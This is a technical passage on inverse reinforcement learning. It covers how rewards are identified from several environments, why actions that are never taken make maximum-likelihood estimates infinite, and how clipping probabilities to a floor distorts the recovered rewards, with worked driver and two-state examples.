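Observations from a second environment can replace a normalising assumption. Suppose a second agent has the same rewards and temperature as the two-state agent but a discount factor of zero, and we observe that it moves from A with probability 0.6. Its choices depend only on immediate rewards, so moving from A must earn log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 more than staying. For the original agent, moving is worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than staying, including future value. The difference in future value must therefore account for the remaining 0.98, which equals 0.9 × (v(B) − v(A)), so v(B) is 1.09 higher than v(A).

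All four rewards now follow, except for a shared constant. Compared with the reward for staying in A, the reward for staying in B is 1.61 higher, and the reward for moving in either direction is about 0.40 higher. Choices cannot determine the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour.

The second agent also lets us test our assumptions, which we couldn't do with only one policy. These rewards imply that the second agent moves from B with probability 0.23. If it moves with any other probability, no single reward fits both agents, and at least one of our assumptions is false.

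Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents are assumed to share a reward but have different discount factors or dynamics, their behaviour either determines the reward up to a constant or shows that no common reward exists, provided that the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for "enough" that a computer can check. When only the discount factor differs, the analyst takes the table of transition probabilities for one action and subtracts each other action's table from it separately. The resulting tables, stacked vertically, must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. In the example the rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1, as required for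 two states.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the reward. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The rank is also sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so Rolland and colleagues give a version of the test for when those probabilities are only estimated.

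Observing one agent up to a deadline can replace observing a second agent. At its last decision, an agent has no future left to consider, so it behaves as though its discount factor were zero. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the analyst knows what the final state is worth, the analyst can determine the reward up to a constant from how the policy changes as the deadline approaches. For the two-state agent, two decisions are enough. The analyst needs many repetitions, because each one shows only one choice per step.

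Some parts of a reward can't be inferred from behaviour, however many environments we observe it in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, one whose changes depend only on its own past, like the weather or the stock market. A driver may hate rain, but she can't change how much of it falls, so any reward or penalty for the rain itself is the same whatever she does and doesn't affect her choices. Her behaviour can still show whether rain makes one road less attractive than another.

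### Choosing which environments to watch

It is often easier to change the environment than to get another demonstration from a person. A robotics laboratory can easily alter the weight or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose the environment for the next demonstration.

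Their method measures how much the optimal policy in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly. If a change to the reward would not affect the policy, demonstrations in that environment provide no information about it. Examples include shaping and altering the reward in a state the agent can never reach. The algorithm first uses each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where demonstrations would provide the most information about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

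They measure success by how much reward an agent loses if it plans with the inferred reward instead of the true one. After the warm-up, their bound on the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are available. In a new environment, an additional loss may remain however much data is collected, because the best policy there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

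In one experiment, the algorithm could choose among 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Without the warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy of 100 demonstrations from mazes taken in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all equally rewarding.

The version with the warm-up, which is the one the guarantees cover, caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues conclude that their theory requires a longer warm-up than the method needs in practice. The mazes had only 49 squares, and the experts were simulated agents that followed the maximum-entropy model exactly, at a temperature the algorithm knew. The experiment therefore shows how much a good choice of environment can help when the model is right, but it doesn't test the method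 on people, who may not follow the model and whose temperature is unknown.

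## Why does an action that is never taken break the calculation?

The inversion requires every action probability to be positive. In ten mornings the driver took road A eight times, road B twice, and roads C and D not at all, so the probabilities estimated from her record are zero for C and D.

### Where the zeros come from

A sampling zero is an action that the agent would sometimes take but did not take in the record. Short records contain many of them. An action with probability 0.05 has a 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, chance of not appearing in ten visits. Sampling zeros are also more common when the agent has many actions to choose from. If an agent chooses evenly among 20 actions and visits a state 20 times, about seven of the actions will be missing from the record.

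The observer can still put an upper limit on the probability of a missing action. If that probability is p, then n visits pass without the action with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5 per cent is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This 95 per cent limit is 0.26 for ten visits and 0.03 for 100. It also applies to the total probability of several missing actions, so after ten visits C and D together might still account for a quarter of the driver's choices.

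A structural zero is an action that the agent never takes, however long the observer watches. Cao and colleagues note that an optimal agent typically uses only one action in each state, which makes every other action a structural zero. Habit and ignorance can also produce structural zeros. A driver who has never heard of road C won't take it even if it is the best road. Sometimes a designer excludes actions on purpose. Zhu, Wang and Nagai (2025), in *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, train policies for medical treatment that vary the dose at random within a narrow range and give every dose outside it a probability of exactly zero. An action may also be unavailable. If roadworks close C, the fact that the driver doesn't take it is no evidence about her rewards, and the observer should remove C from the list of actions.

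If a finite record contains no trips on C, an observer cannot be certain whether the driver never takes C (a structural zero) or takes it with a small probability p. Suppose the observer initially thinks it equally likely that she never takes C and that she takes it with probability 0.05. Ten mornings without C raise the probability of a structural zero from 50 to 63 per cent, and 100 mornings raise it to 99 per cent. But if the alternative is that she takes C one morning in 100,000, then 100 mornings leave the probability at about 50 per cent. A longer record without C lowers the upper limit on p but never brings it to zero, whereas a single trip on C would rule out a structural zero.

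The maximum-entropy model gives every available action a positive probability, so an observer who accepts the model must attribute any action's absence from the data to the limited size of the sample.

### No finite reward produces a zero

For a single choice, the inversion reduces to r(a) = λ log π(a) plus a constant. With λ = 1 and a constant of zero, a road with probability 0.01 has a reward of −4.6, and one with probability 0.0001 has a reward of −9.2. The reward falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Conversely, any finite reward for C, however low, gives it a positive probability.

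An observer could set the reward for C and D to −∞, and the softmax would then reproduce the empirical policy exactly, because exp(−∞) is zero. But ten mornings of data cannot justify what this reward implies. Adding any payment to −∞ leaves −∞, so the model predicts that a million pounds would not get the driver onto road C. The model also cannot compare C with D, because −∞ minus −∞ has no definite value. If A and B both closed, predicting her choice would mean dividing zero by zero.

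### The likelihood has no maximum

Maximum likelihood avoids taking the logarithm of the empirical policy, so it might seem to avoid the problem. With λ = 1 and a separate reward for each road, the log-likelihood of the ten mornings is

8r(A) + 2r(B) − 10 log(exp r(A) + exp r(B) + exp r(C) + exp r(D))

The rewards for C and D appear only in the last term, so lowering them always raises the likelihood. In the table, A stays at 0 and B at −1.39, which keeps A four times as likely as B.

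| Reward for C and for D | Chance of taking C or D | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | −9.63 |
| −2 | 0.18 | −6.96 |
| −5 | 0.011 | −5.11 |
| −10 | 0.00007 | −5.0047 |
| Limit at −∞ | 0 | −5.0040 |

No finite reward reaches the limit, so the likelihood has no maximum. At a maximum, the slope of the log-likelihood would be zero, which requires the recorded and modelled feature averages to match. The feature for C is 1 for a trip on C and 0 otherwise. Its recorded average is zero, but its average under the model is π(C), which is always positive, so the slope never reaches zero.

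The original maximum-entropy problem does have a solution, which is the empirical policy itself, with an entropy of 0.50. No other distribution matches the recorded frequencies of all four roads. But no finite multipliers exist for C and D, because the multipliers are the same rewards that we try to find by maximum likelihood. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves this equivalence for rewards that are linear in features.

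Statisticians have known about this failure since the 1960s. *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (Fienberg and Rinaldo, 2012) covers models in which the logarithm of each expected count is a linear function of the parameters. The softmax with one reward per road is a simple case. The paper attributes missing estimates to certain patterns of sampling zeros, which can occur in small tables of counts and are very likely in large, sparse ones. Records of behaviour with many states and actions are usually large and sparse.

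The same failure, called separation, occurs in logistic regression, which is the softmax for two actions. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (Eck and Geyer, 2018) gives an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the predictor is 40 or less and 1 whenever it is 60 or more. Suppose the predictor is the tunnel toll in pence, and outcome 1 means that the driver takes the bridge. The observer wants to estimate how much each penny lowers the tunnel's reward. If her switching point is 50 pence and each penny lowers the reward by 0.1, her eight recorded choices have a probability of 36 per cent. At 0.5 per penny the probability is 98.7 per cent, and at 1 it is 99.99 per cent. The probability keeps rising as the assumed effect grows, so the estimate is infinite. The driver took each road four times, so the estimate can be infinite even when every action appears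 in the record, provided that the toll perfectly separates her tunnel choices from her bridge choices.

Software often hides the problem. Eck and Geyer describe the usual algorithm as climbing until the likelihood stops improving noticeably, at which point the estimates are still infinitely far from where the likelihood is highest. In the four-roads example, stopping within 0.0001 of the limit gives a reward of about −12 for C and D, while a tolerance of 0.00000001 gives about −21. The two sets of rewards predict almost the same behaviour, and the difference between them comes entirely from the stopping rule. The usual formula for standard errors gives about 141 for the first estimate and 14,000 for the second, which should alert a careful analyst.

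According to Fienberg and Rinaldo, most programs gave no warning other than slow, unstable or failed convergence. Eck and Geyer look for a more reliable sign in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each combination of features varies under the fitted model. A combination that barely varies shows the direction in which the estimates are diverging to infinity. Their method can raise false alarms when features nearly duplicate one another, because some combination of those features also barely varies.

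### How one infinity reaches other rewards

So far the infinities have affected only the roads that the driver never took, but a normalisation can spread them to the others. If the analyst anchors A at zero, B has a reward of −1.39 and only C and D are infinite. If the analyst anchors C instead, the reward of every other road is the logarithm of its probability minus the logarithm of zero, so A and B are both plus infinity and D is undefined. Requiring the four rewards to average zero causes the same problem, because the analyst has to subtract the average of the logarithms, which is −∞, from each one. It is therefore risky to set the reward for doing nothing to zero if the agent in the record always did something.

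Rarely taken actions also cause problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a bound on the error in the reward that grows with the square root of the largest value of μ/π, where μ is the reference distribution in the normalisation and π is the agent's policy. With four actions and equal weights in μ, this square root is 5 if the rarest action has probability 0.01, and 50 if it has probability 0.0001. If the probability is zero, the bound is infinite. The square root stays small if μ puts weight only on actions that the agent takes often.

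The paper also compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an older method that learns how to normalise only from the occasions when the agent took the anchor action. As the number of available actions in a simulation rose from 5 to 40, the number of anchor actions in the data fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while the error of GenPQR, which learns from every action, stayed below 0.5.

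Infinities also spread between states, because the reward for an action depends on v, the soft value that the normalisation assigns to the next state. The agent with two places, A and B, moves from A with probability 0.8 and from B with probability 0.1. The table shows how its rewards change as the probability of moving from B shrinks while its behaviour in A stays the same, if the analyst requires the rewards in each state to average zero.

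| Probability of moving from B | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 1.67 | −1.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 2.95 | −2.95 |
| 0.00000001 | 3.04 | −3.04 | 5.48 | −5.48 |

As an action in B becomes rarer, the rewards in A eventually reverse. This happens because v(B) must rise to keep the average in B at zero, and the formula subtracts 0.9 × v(B) from the reward for moving to B. If the action's probability is exactly zero, v(B) is infinite and none of the four rewards is usable.

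In a larger environment, a single untaken action can spoil the inferred reward in every state from which μ can reach it. GenPQR's Q-value is the expected discounted total of the log-probabilities an agent would collect by following μ, so it is −∞ if μ has any chance of reaching an untaken action. Discounting and low probabilities can't shrink this infinite penalty as they would a finite penalty on a distant action.

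Setting the reward for staying to zero in both places prevents this, because the agent stays at least sometimes in each. If it never moves from B, the reward for moving from A is then 15.87, and only the reward for moving from B is infinite. When the agent takes the anchor action at least sometimes in every state, only the actions it never takes have infinite rewards.

A zero probability also causes a problem when the analyst skips the normalisation and compares plans using the log-policy as the reward. Any plan that might use an untaken action has a value of −∞, so two such plans cannot be ranked against each other.

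### States that the agent never visits

If the agent never visits a state, the empirical policy there is zero divided by zero. This differs from never taking an action in a state the agent visits often. The driver's ten mornings without C are some evidence that C is unattractive, provided that it was available, but the record contains no evidence about the turns at a junction she never reaches, so every policy at that junction fits it. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer can never identify rewards in states that are impossible to reach from the starting state. In a finite record, the same problem arises for states that the agent could have reached but didn't.

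An unvisited state can affect the rewards inferred for other states. Suppose the tunnel has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a diversion that the driver has not yet met. The reward for the tunnel depends on v at the diversion, which the observer has to guess because a normalisation that uses the log-policy there cannot supply it. With γ = 0.9, a guess that is wrong by 10 changes the tunnel's reward by only 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, so an error about a rare state does limited harm as long as it is finite.

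Often the agent has not visited a state because it never took the action that leads there. The record then lacks both the consequences of that action and the choices that would have followed. Cao and colleagues estimate transition probabilities by counting how often each next state follows each action in a record, so they have no counts for an action that was never taken. Even if the observer knew the true probability of the agent taking that action, this would determine only the action's soft Q-value relative to the others. To separate the immediate reward from the future value, the observer would still need outside knowledge of where the action leads.

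### When the estimates stay finite

A zero probability causes no problem in quantities that weight each action's logarithm by its probability, because p log p approaches zero as p does. For example, p log p is −0.046 at p = 0.01 and −0.0009 at p = 0.0001. Researchers therefore count 0 log 0 as zero. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention in extending the method to large populations of interacting agents. With the same convention, the entropy of the driver's empirical policy is 0.50, even though two of its logarithms are infinite.

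The same convention keeps the usual measure of fit finite. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the empirical policy to the model is

Σ (empirical π(a)) × log(empirical π(a) / model π(a))

When the divergence is weighted by the empirical probabilities, untaken actions have zero weight and drop out. For rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −5, the divergence is 0.11. An algorithm can therefore finish and report an excellent fit without encountering an infinity. If the model's probabilities are the weights instead, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives C and D positive probability while their empirical probabilities are zero. Zhu and colleagues encounter the reverse problem with policies that exclude some actions. If the data contain an excluded action, its log-likelihood is −∞.

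Restricting the reward to a few shared features usually keeps the estimates finite as well. Suppose roads A to D take 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and the driver cares only about time. Her recorded average is 12 minutes. A weight of −0.178 per minute matches this average and gives the four roads probabilities of 0.832, 0.140, 0.024 and 0.004. Relative to A, the reward is −3.6 for C and −5.3 for D. Both are finite because the analyst assumed that each extra minute lowers the reward by the same amount. The estimate for the 40-minute road is based only on her choices between the 10-minute and 20-minute roads.

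The feature weights also become infinite if the recorded averages lie on the boundary of the achievable region. If the driver had taken A every morning, her average would be 10 minutes, the lowest possible. Any finite weight gives the slower roads some probability, which raises the model's average above 10 minutes, so no finite weight matches the record. *A local approach to estimation in discrete loglinear models* (2015) summarises a theorem by Fienberg and Rinaldo that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when the recorded totals lie in the interior of the achievable region.

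With several features, the boundary can be hard to spot. Suppose the driver cares about tolls as well as time.

| Road | Minutes | Toll | Total cost at 30p per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | £4 | £7 |
| B | 20 | £1 | £7 |
| C | 30 | £1 | £10 |
| D | 40 | £0 | £12 |

She averages 12 minutes and £3.40, both well within their possible ranges. But if time is valued at 30p per minute, A and B have the same total cost, which is lower than that of C or D. Increasing the weight on total cost makes C and D less likely without changing the relative probabilities of A and B, so the likelihood keeps rising as before.

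*Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) gives the general condition. No finite estimate exists if the features can express a penalty that falls on at least one option but on nothing the agent did. The likelihood then approaches its highest value only as the reward weights grow without bound, and the distribution approaches one confined to the options without the penalty. For the driver, these are A and B.

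The estimated ratio of reward to temperature is infinite exactly when the features can express a non-trivial reward, meaning one that does not make all options equal, under which every recorded choice is optimal. An agent that makes no mistakes under such a reward behaves as if its temperature were zero. A finite estimate therefore requires the agent to have made at least one mistake, which the maximum-entropy model tolerates, under every non-trivial reward that the features can express.

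Luck can also make the averages impossible to match. Suppose the tunnel is clear 70 per cent of the time, but the driver found it clear on every recorded morning. Her average journey may then be faster than any policy could achieve in the long run. A method that matches feature averages under the true transition probabilities would have no finite solution, even if her choices were far from perfect.

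### Which reward differences survive

We can still compare A and B despite the zero counts for C and D. The estimated difference in reward between A and B is still 1.39λ, whatever the true probabilities of C and D, because it depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The estimate is imprecise. At λ = 1, its standard error is √(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.79, so a rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.16 to 2.94. In problems with several decisions, we can likewise estimate the difference in soft Q-value between two actions that the agent took in the same state, but converting it into a difference in immediate reward also requires finite values for the next states.

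The record sets only an upper limit on the reward of a road the driver never took, relative to the roads she did take. Eck and Geyer recommend one-sided confidence intervals for such cases, because the estimate lies at the edge of the possible values. If A's reward is 0 and B's is −1.39, an upper limit of 0.26 on C's probability corresponds to a reward of −0.83, so C's reward lies somewhere between −∞ and −0.83. This limit falls slowly as the record grows, if the driver keeps taking A and B in the same proportions and never takes C.

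| Mornings without C | Highest plausible probability of C | Highest plausible reward for C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | −0.83 |
| 100 | 0.030 | −3.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | −5.59 |

After ten mornings the limit for C is above the estimate for B, so C may be the better road even though the driver took B twice and never took C. After 100 mornings the limit for C is well below the estimate for B. These limits assume that the driver follows the model and could have taken C. If she has never heard of C, we can't infer a limit on how good it is from her choices, however many mornings we observe.

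We can't tell from the ten mornings whether C is better than D, because both roads have the same count and the same upper limit, and neither has a lower limit. Any ranking of the two has to come from an assumption, such as a shared penalty per minute.

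## What does clipping the probabilities do to the recovered reward?

The simplest way to get finite rewards for roads C and D is to replace their zero probabilities with a small number before taking logarithms. The analyst chooses a floor ε, such as 0.001, raises every probability below ε to ε, and then divides the probabilities in each state by their new total so that they sum to one again. For the driver's ten mornings, a floor of 0.001 turns the empirical policy of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0 into 0.798, 0.200, 0.001 and 0.001. All four logarithms are now finite, so the inversion runs.

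### Who clips, and with what floor

Papers tend to treat clipping as a numerical detail. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) mentions it in two footnotes. Its method assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent and solves a set of linear equations in each state for rewards that match the observed action probabilities. One footnote suggests adding a small ε to zero probabilities for numerical stability. The other covers a neural-network version that clips the log-probabilities and updates the reward only for actions whose estimated probability exceeds ε. The reward for the remaining actions is whatever the network outputs. Both footnotes specify only that ε is much smaller than 1.

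*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives one sentence of advice on clipping, which refers to work on truncated importance sampling, where statisticians cap extreme weights when they average a sample. The comparison is loose because a capped weight affects one term in an average, whereas a clipped logarithm largely determines the action's reward. In its simulations, the paper clips the estimated probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 and renormalises them. With λ = 1, two actions in the same state then differ in soft Q-value by at most log 99, or about 4.6.

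A floor of 0.01 also distorts the probabilities more when there are many actions. The paper's largest simulation has 40. If an agent always took the same action, clipping and renormalising would lower that action's probability from 1 to 0.72 and spread the other 0.28 over 39 actions that the agent never takes.

Belomestny and colleagues build the floor into the estimation instead. They fit the policy by maximum likelihood and consider only policies that give every action at least some probability α. They also give a condition under which the agent's true policy has a floor. If the soft Q-values in a state never differ by more than Γ, then every one of k actions has a probability of at least

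1 / (1 + (k − 1) exp(Γ/λ))

By this formula, with four actions and λ = 1, a floor of 0.01 is safe if no action is more than 3.5 worse than the best one. A floor of 0.001 allows a difference of 5.8, and a floor of one millionth allows 12.7. Choosing ε therefore amounts to guessing how much worse than the best action another can be, which is one of the things the analyst wanted to learn from the record.

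### The four roads with different floors

We calculate the floor's effect on the driver's rewards by hand. These figures, like those in this section's other worked examples, are our own and not published results. We set λ to 1 and ignore renormalisation, because it subtracts the same small amount from all four logarithms and doesn't change the differences between roads.

The reward gap between A and an unseen road is log(0.8/ε), where ε is the floor. This is 4.4 at a floor of 0.01, 6.7 at 0.001 and 13.6 at one millionth. The gap between A and B is 1.39 at every floor, because clipping changes neither of their probabilities. The individual rewards also depend on the normalisation.

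| Normalisation | Floor ε | A | B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A earns 0 | 0.01 | 0 | −1.39 | −4.38 |
| A earns 0 | 0.001 | 0 | −1.39 | −6.68 |
| A earns 0 | 0.000001 | 0 | −1.39 | −13.59 |
| Average of 0 | 0.01 | 2.54 | 1.15 | −1.84 |
| Average of 0 | 0.001 | 3.69 | 2.30 | −3.00 |
| Average of 0 | 0.000001 | 7.14 | 5.76 | −6.45 |
| C earns 0 | 0.01 | 4.38 | 3.00 | 0 |
| C earns 0 | 0.001 | 6.68 | 5.30 | 0 |
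| C earns 0 | 0.000001 | 13.59 | 12.21 | 0 |

If the analyst anchors A, which the driver took, the floor changes only the rewards for the two roads she never took. If the rewards must average zero, A's reward nearly triples as ε falls from 0.01 to one millionth, although the record of A is the same. If the analyst anchors C, the floor changes only the rewards for A and B.

An analyst can end up in the last situation unintentionally. Kalweit and colleagues have a version of their method that learns from one observed move at a time and updates the reward only for the action the agent has just taken. If all rewards start at zero, C and D stay there. With a floor of 0.001, A and B then settle at 6.68 and 5.30, the same values as if C were the anchor.

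We cannot tell from the ten mornings which floor is right. They are compatible with any reward for C that is at least 0.83 below A's, and all three floors give C a reward in that range.

### What is left as the floor falls

Once the analyst has fixed the normalisation, the recovered reward is a linear function of the log-policy. We can therefore split it into a part that comes from the observed frequencies and a part that comes from the floor:

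recovered reward = r₁ + log(1/ε) × r₂

The analyst gets r₁ by running the inversion with the usual logarithms for observed actions and 0 for unseen ones, and r₂ by running it with 0 for observed actions and −1 for unseen ones. Neither part depends on ε. If each part averages zero across the four roads, r₁ is 0.24, −1.15, 0.46 and 0.46, and r₂ is 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. At a floor of 0.001, log(1/ε) is 6.91, so A's reward is 0.24 + 3.45 = 3.69, as in the table.

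As ε approaches zero, log(1/ε) grows without limit while r₁ stays the same. The recovered reward divided by log(1/ε) therefore tends to r₂, which depends only on which actions appear in the record, not on how often the agent took them.

This happens well before ε gets extremely small. At a floor of 0.01, the split between seen and unseen roads already accounts for 93 per cent of the variance of the four rewards, and at one millionth for more than 99 per cent. Suppose a second driver had the opposite preference to the first driver's, taking B eight times and A twice. With a floor of one millionth, the rewards inferred for the two drivers would have a correlation of 0.99.

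Clipping also gives all unseen actions the same reward. Suppose the first driver's true probabilities for roads A, B, C and D are 0.76, 0.19, 0.049 and 0.001. There is then about a 60 per cent chance that she takes neither C nor D in ten mornings. If so, clipping gives C and D the same reward, although C's true reward is higher by log 49, or 3.9. Relative to A, the true rewards are −2.7 for C and −6.6 for D. A floor of 0.001 is almost right for D but far too low for C, and no single floor can be right for both.

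The floor is also the same however many times the observer saw the agent act in a state. Suppose the agent visits one state once and another 1,000 times, and takes the same action on every visit. With a floor of 0.001, every other action ends up 6.9 below the chosen one in both states. Yet at 95% confidence, the other actions could together have a probability of up to 0.95 in the state visited once, but only up to 0.003 in the state visited 1,000 times.

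A longer record corrects some of these errors, but only for actions whose true probability is above the floor. With a fixed floor of 0.01, D's probability of 0.001 stays clipped however many mornings the observer adds, and the gap between C and D settles at 1.6 instead of 3.9. In a state visited 1,000 times, the same floor assigns equal rewards to an action taken five times and one never taken. A much lower floor avoids this problem but exaggerates the effect of single observations. With ε at one millionth, taking C once in ten visits rather than never raises its reward by 11.5 relative to D's.

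### How the floor affects earlier decisions

When the agent cares about the future, putting a floor on the probabilities in one state also changes the rewards we recover in the states that lead to it. Suppose we watch another driver for eight mornings. At her first junction she turns left four times and right four times. Each turn leads to a second junction with four exits, all of which end the trip. After turning left, she takes each exit once. After turning right, she takes two of the exits twice each and never takes the other two.

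If the rewards in each state must average zero, the soft value v of a second junction equals minus the average of its four log-probabilities. This is 1.39 for the left junction and 3.80 for the right junction, where two probabilities are clipped at a floor of 0.001. With γ = 0.9, the inversion subtracts 0.9 times these values from the rewards for the two turns, so the right turn's reward is 2.17 lower than the left turn's, although the driver took both equally often. Lowering the floor to one millionth increases the difference to 5.28.

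In general, this normalisation lowers the reward for an action by γ × log(1/ε) × the share of unseen actions in the next state. If the driver really uses all the exits equally often, the correct difference between the turns is zero, and turning right gets a lower reward only because of chance and the floor. If the two unseen exits were closed and the analyst removed them from the list of actions, the reward for turning right would instead be 0.62 higher than for turning left.

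For the agent with two places, A and B, the order of the rewards in A reversed as moves from B became rarer. If the record contains no moves from B, that order depends on the floor used for the probability of moving from B, even if the analyst has thousands of observations from A. When the rewards in each state average zero, a floor of 0.01 gives rewards in A of 0.07 for moving and −0.07 for staying, while a floor of 0.001 gives −0.45 for moving and 0.45 for staying.

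If the anchor is an action that the agent takes in every state, the floor affects only the unseen actions. This choice confined the infinities to the same actions. The rewards for observed actions are then stable, but they are still wrong if the anchor is wrong.

### Why the damage is easy to miss

After clipping and renormalising, every action has a positive probability, so the theorem of Cao and colleagues applies. The recovered reward is finite and reproduces the clipped policy exactly in the original environment. The clipped policy is also very close to the empirical one. For the driver's four roads, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the empirical policy to the clipped one is 0.02 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.000002 with a floor of one millionth. An analyst who chose the floor by minimising this divergence would always prefer a smaller floor, even though the rewards grow without limit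 as the floor falls.

Tests on new data from the same environment are not much more informative. In one simulation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares five ways of deriving a reward from the same estimated policy. All five score the same at predicting held-out actions, because that score depends only on the policy, but their mean squared errors against the true reward range from 0.63 to 3.40. These differences come from how each method constructs the reward, not from clipping, but they show that a good prediction score is weak evidence that a reward is accurate.

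Errors appear when the environment changes. Suppose someone locks the door between the two places, so that an agent in A stays there whichever action it takes. Both actions now lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. The table gives the predicted probability that the agent tries to move, calculated from rewards that average zero in each state.

| Floor ε | Tries to move from A, door open | Tries to move from A, door locked |
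|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The three rewards are indistinguishable in A when the door is open, but when it is locked, the behaviour they predict ranges from slightly preferring to move to almost never moving. If the agent's true probability of moving from B is one in 10,000 and the normalisation is correct, the probability of moving with the door locked should be 0.13.

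The same weakness can appear in a single decision when the options or payoffs change. If roads A and B both close, the clipped reward predicts that the driver will choose C and D equally often. With the true probabilities of 0.049 for C and 0.001 for D, she would choose C 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that A and B differ only by a £2 toll, which makes one unit of reward worth £1.44. If a council wants to pay her enough to make C as attractive as A, the correct payment is £3.96. The clipped reward gives £6.32 at a floor of 0.01, £9.64 at 0.001 and £19.61 at one millionth.

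Cao and colleagues connect this difference between imitation and transfer to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic models. Lucas argued that people's best way of making decisions changes when the rules they live under change, so a model of their past decisions can't reliably predict their response to a new policy. Inferring a reward to predict behaviour in new circumstances is an attempt to avoid this problem, but clipping reintroduces it wherever those circumstances make unseen actions relevant.

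Kalweit and colleagues use inferred rewards in this more demanding way. They infer a reward from demonstrations of lane changes on a simulated motorway, then plan with additional rules, such as keeping right, that the demonstrators did not have to follow. The planner considers only actions the rules allow, so if the rules forbid everything the demonstrators did in some situation, it has to choose among actions whose rewards come from the floor or the network's extrapolation, as well as from the estimated future. They report competent driving after 30 minutes of demonstrations, so this does not always prevent good driving, but success on one task does not show that the rewards for the unseen actions are right.

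### What the error bounds cover

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves a bound on GenPQR's error that adds up several sources, including the regressions that estimate the Q-values. Besides the ratio of μ to π, the bound contains a factor directly relevant to clipping, √(2/p), which multiplies the error in the estimated policy. Here p is a lower limit on the action probabilities.

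The factor comes from converting an error in probabilities into an error in logarithms. Let x be the logarithm of an action's estimated probability divided by its true probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true policy to the estimate is the average of −x, weighted by the true probabilities. The average of exp(x) is 1, since the estimated probabilities sum to one, so the divergence also equals the average of exp(x) − 1 − x. If all the true and estimated probabilities are at least p, then exp(x) is never below p. The curve exp(x) − 1 − x therefore bends upwards at least as fast as px²/2, which gives

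average of x² ≤ (2/p) × divergence

The square root of the left-hand side is the typical error in the log-policy. If the divergence is 0.0001, which would be a very good fit, the typical error is at most 0.14 when p is 0.01, and at most 14 when p is one millionth. The paper notes that this part of the bound can be large when the agent is nearly deterministic, for example at a low temperature.

A higher floor doesn't necessarily make p larger or the reward more accurate, because p must be a lower limit on both the agent's true probabilities and the estimates, and clipping raises only the estimates. If the agent takes C once in a million visits, p can be no higher than one millionth, whatever floor the analyst uses. If the agent never takes C, no positive p exists and the theorem does not apply. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so a large value doesn't prove that the reward is bad.

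The theorem also requires the estimated policy to be close to the true one. If the true probability of some action is below a fixed clipping floor, the estimate cannot converge to the true policy, even with unlimited data.

A small bound also doesn't guarantee an accurate reward for every action, because it limits the root-mean-square error, which weights each action by how often the agent takes it. Suppose the true probability of C is one millionth and the analyst clips it to 0.01. The logarithm is then wrong by 9.2, but C is so rare that this adds at most about 0.009 to the root-mean-square error.

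The result from Belomestny and colleagues depends much less on the floor. Apart from a constant, it replaces the factor 2/p with log(1/α) + 2, where α is the floor in the fitted policies. As the floor falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, 2/p rises from 200 to two million, while log(1/α) + 2 rises only from 6.6 to 15.8.

The bound still holds when the agent's true policy falls below the floor, because it includes the divergence between that policy and the closest one that respects the floor. For a driver who never takes C or D, a floor of 0.001 adds a divergence of only 0.002. But the measure of error is again weighted by the agent's behaviour, so C and D have no weight. The bound can therefore be small even though it contains no information about how much the driver dislikes either road.

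The published simulations of GenPQR do not establish how well clipping works for unseen actions. In a test with 20 actions, the best version had a mean squared error of 0.210 when weighted by the agent's behaviour and 0.227 when all actions counted equally, so the rarer actions were not much harder to estimate. However, the simulation was designed so that the agent would not concentrate on a few actions, and it used a second data set to fix the normalisation. Data with many structural zeros would be a much harder test.

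### When clipping is good enough

Clipping is easy to apply to any estimated policy and always produces finite rewards. It also ranks seen actions above unseen ones, which is the most plausible order. If both roads were available, the agent probably prefers one it has taken many times to one it has never taken, although ten mornings are too few to be confident that it prefers B to C.

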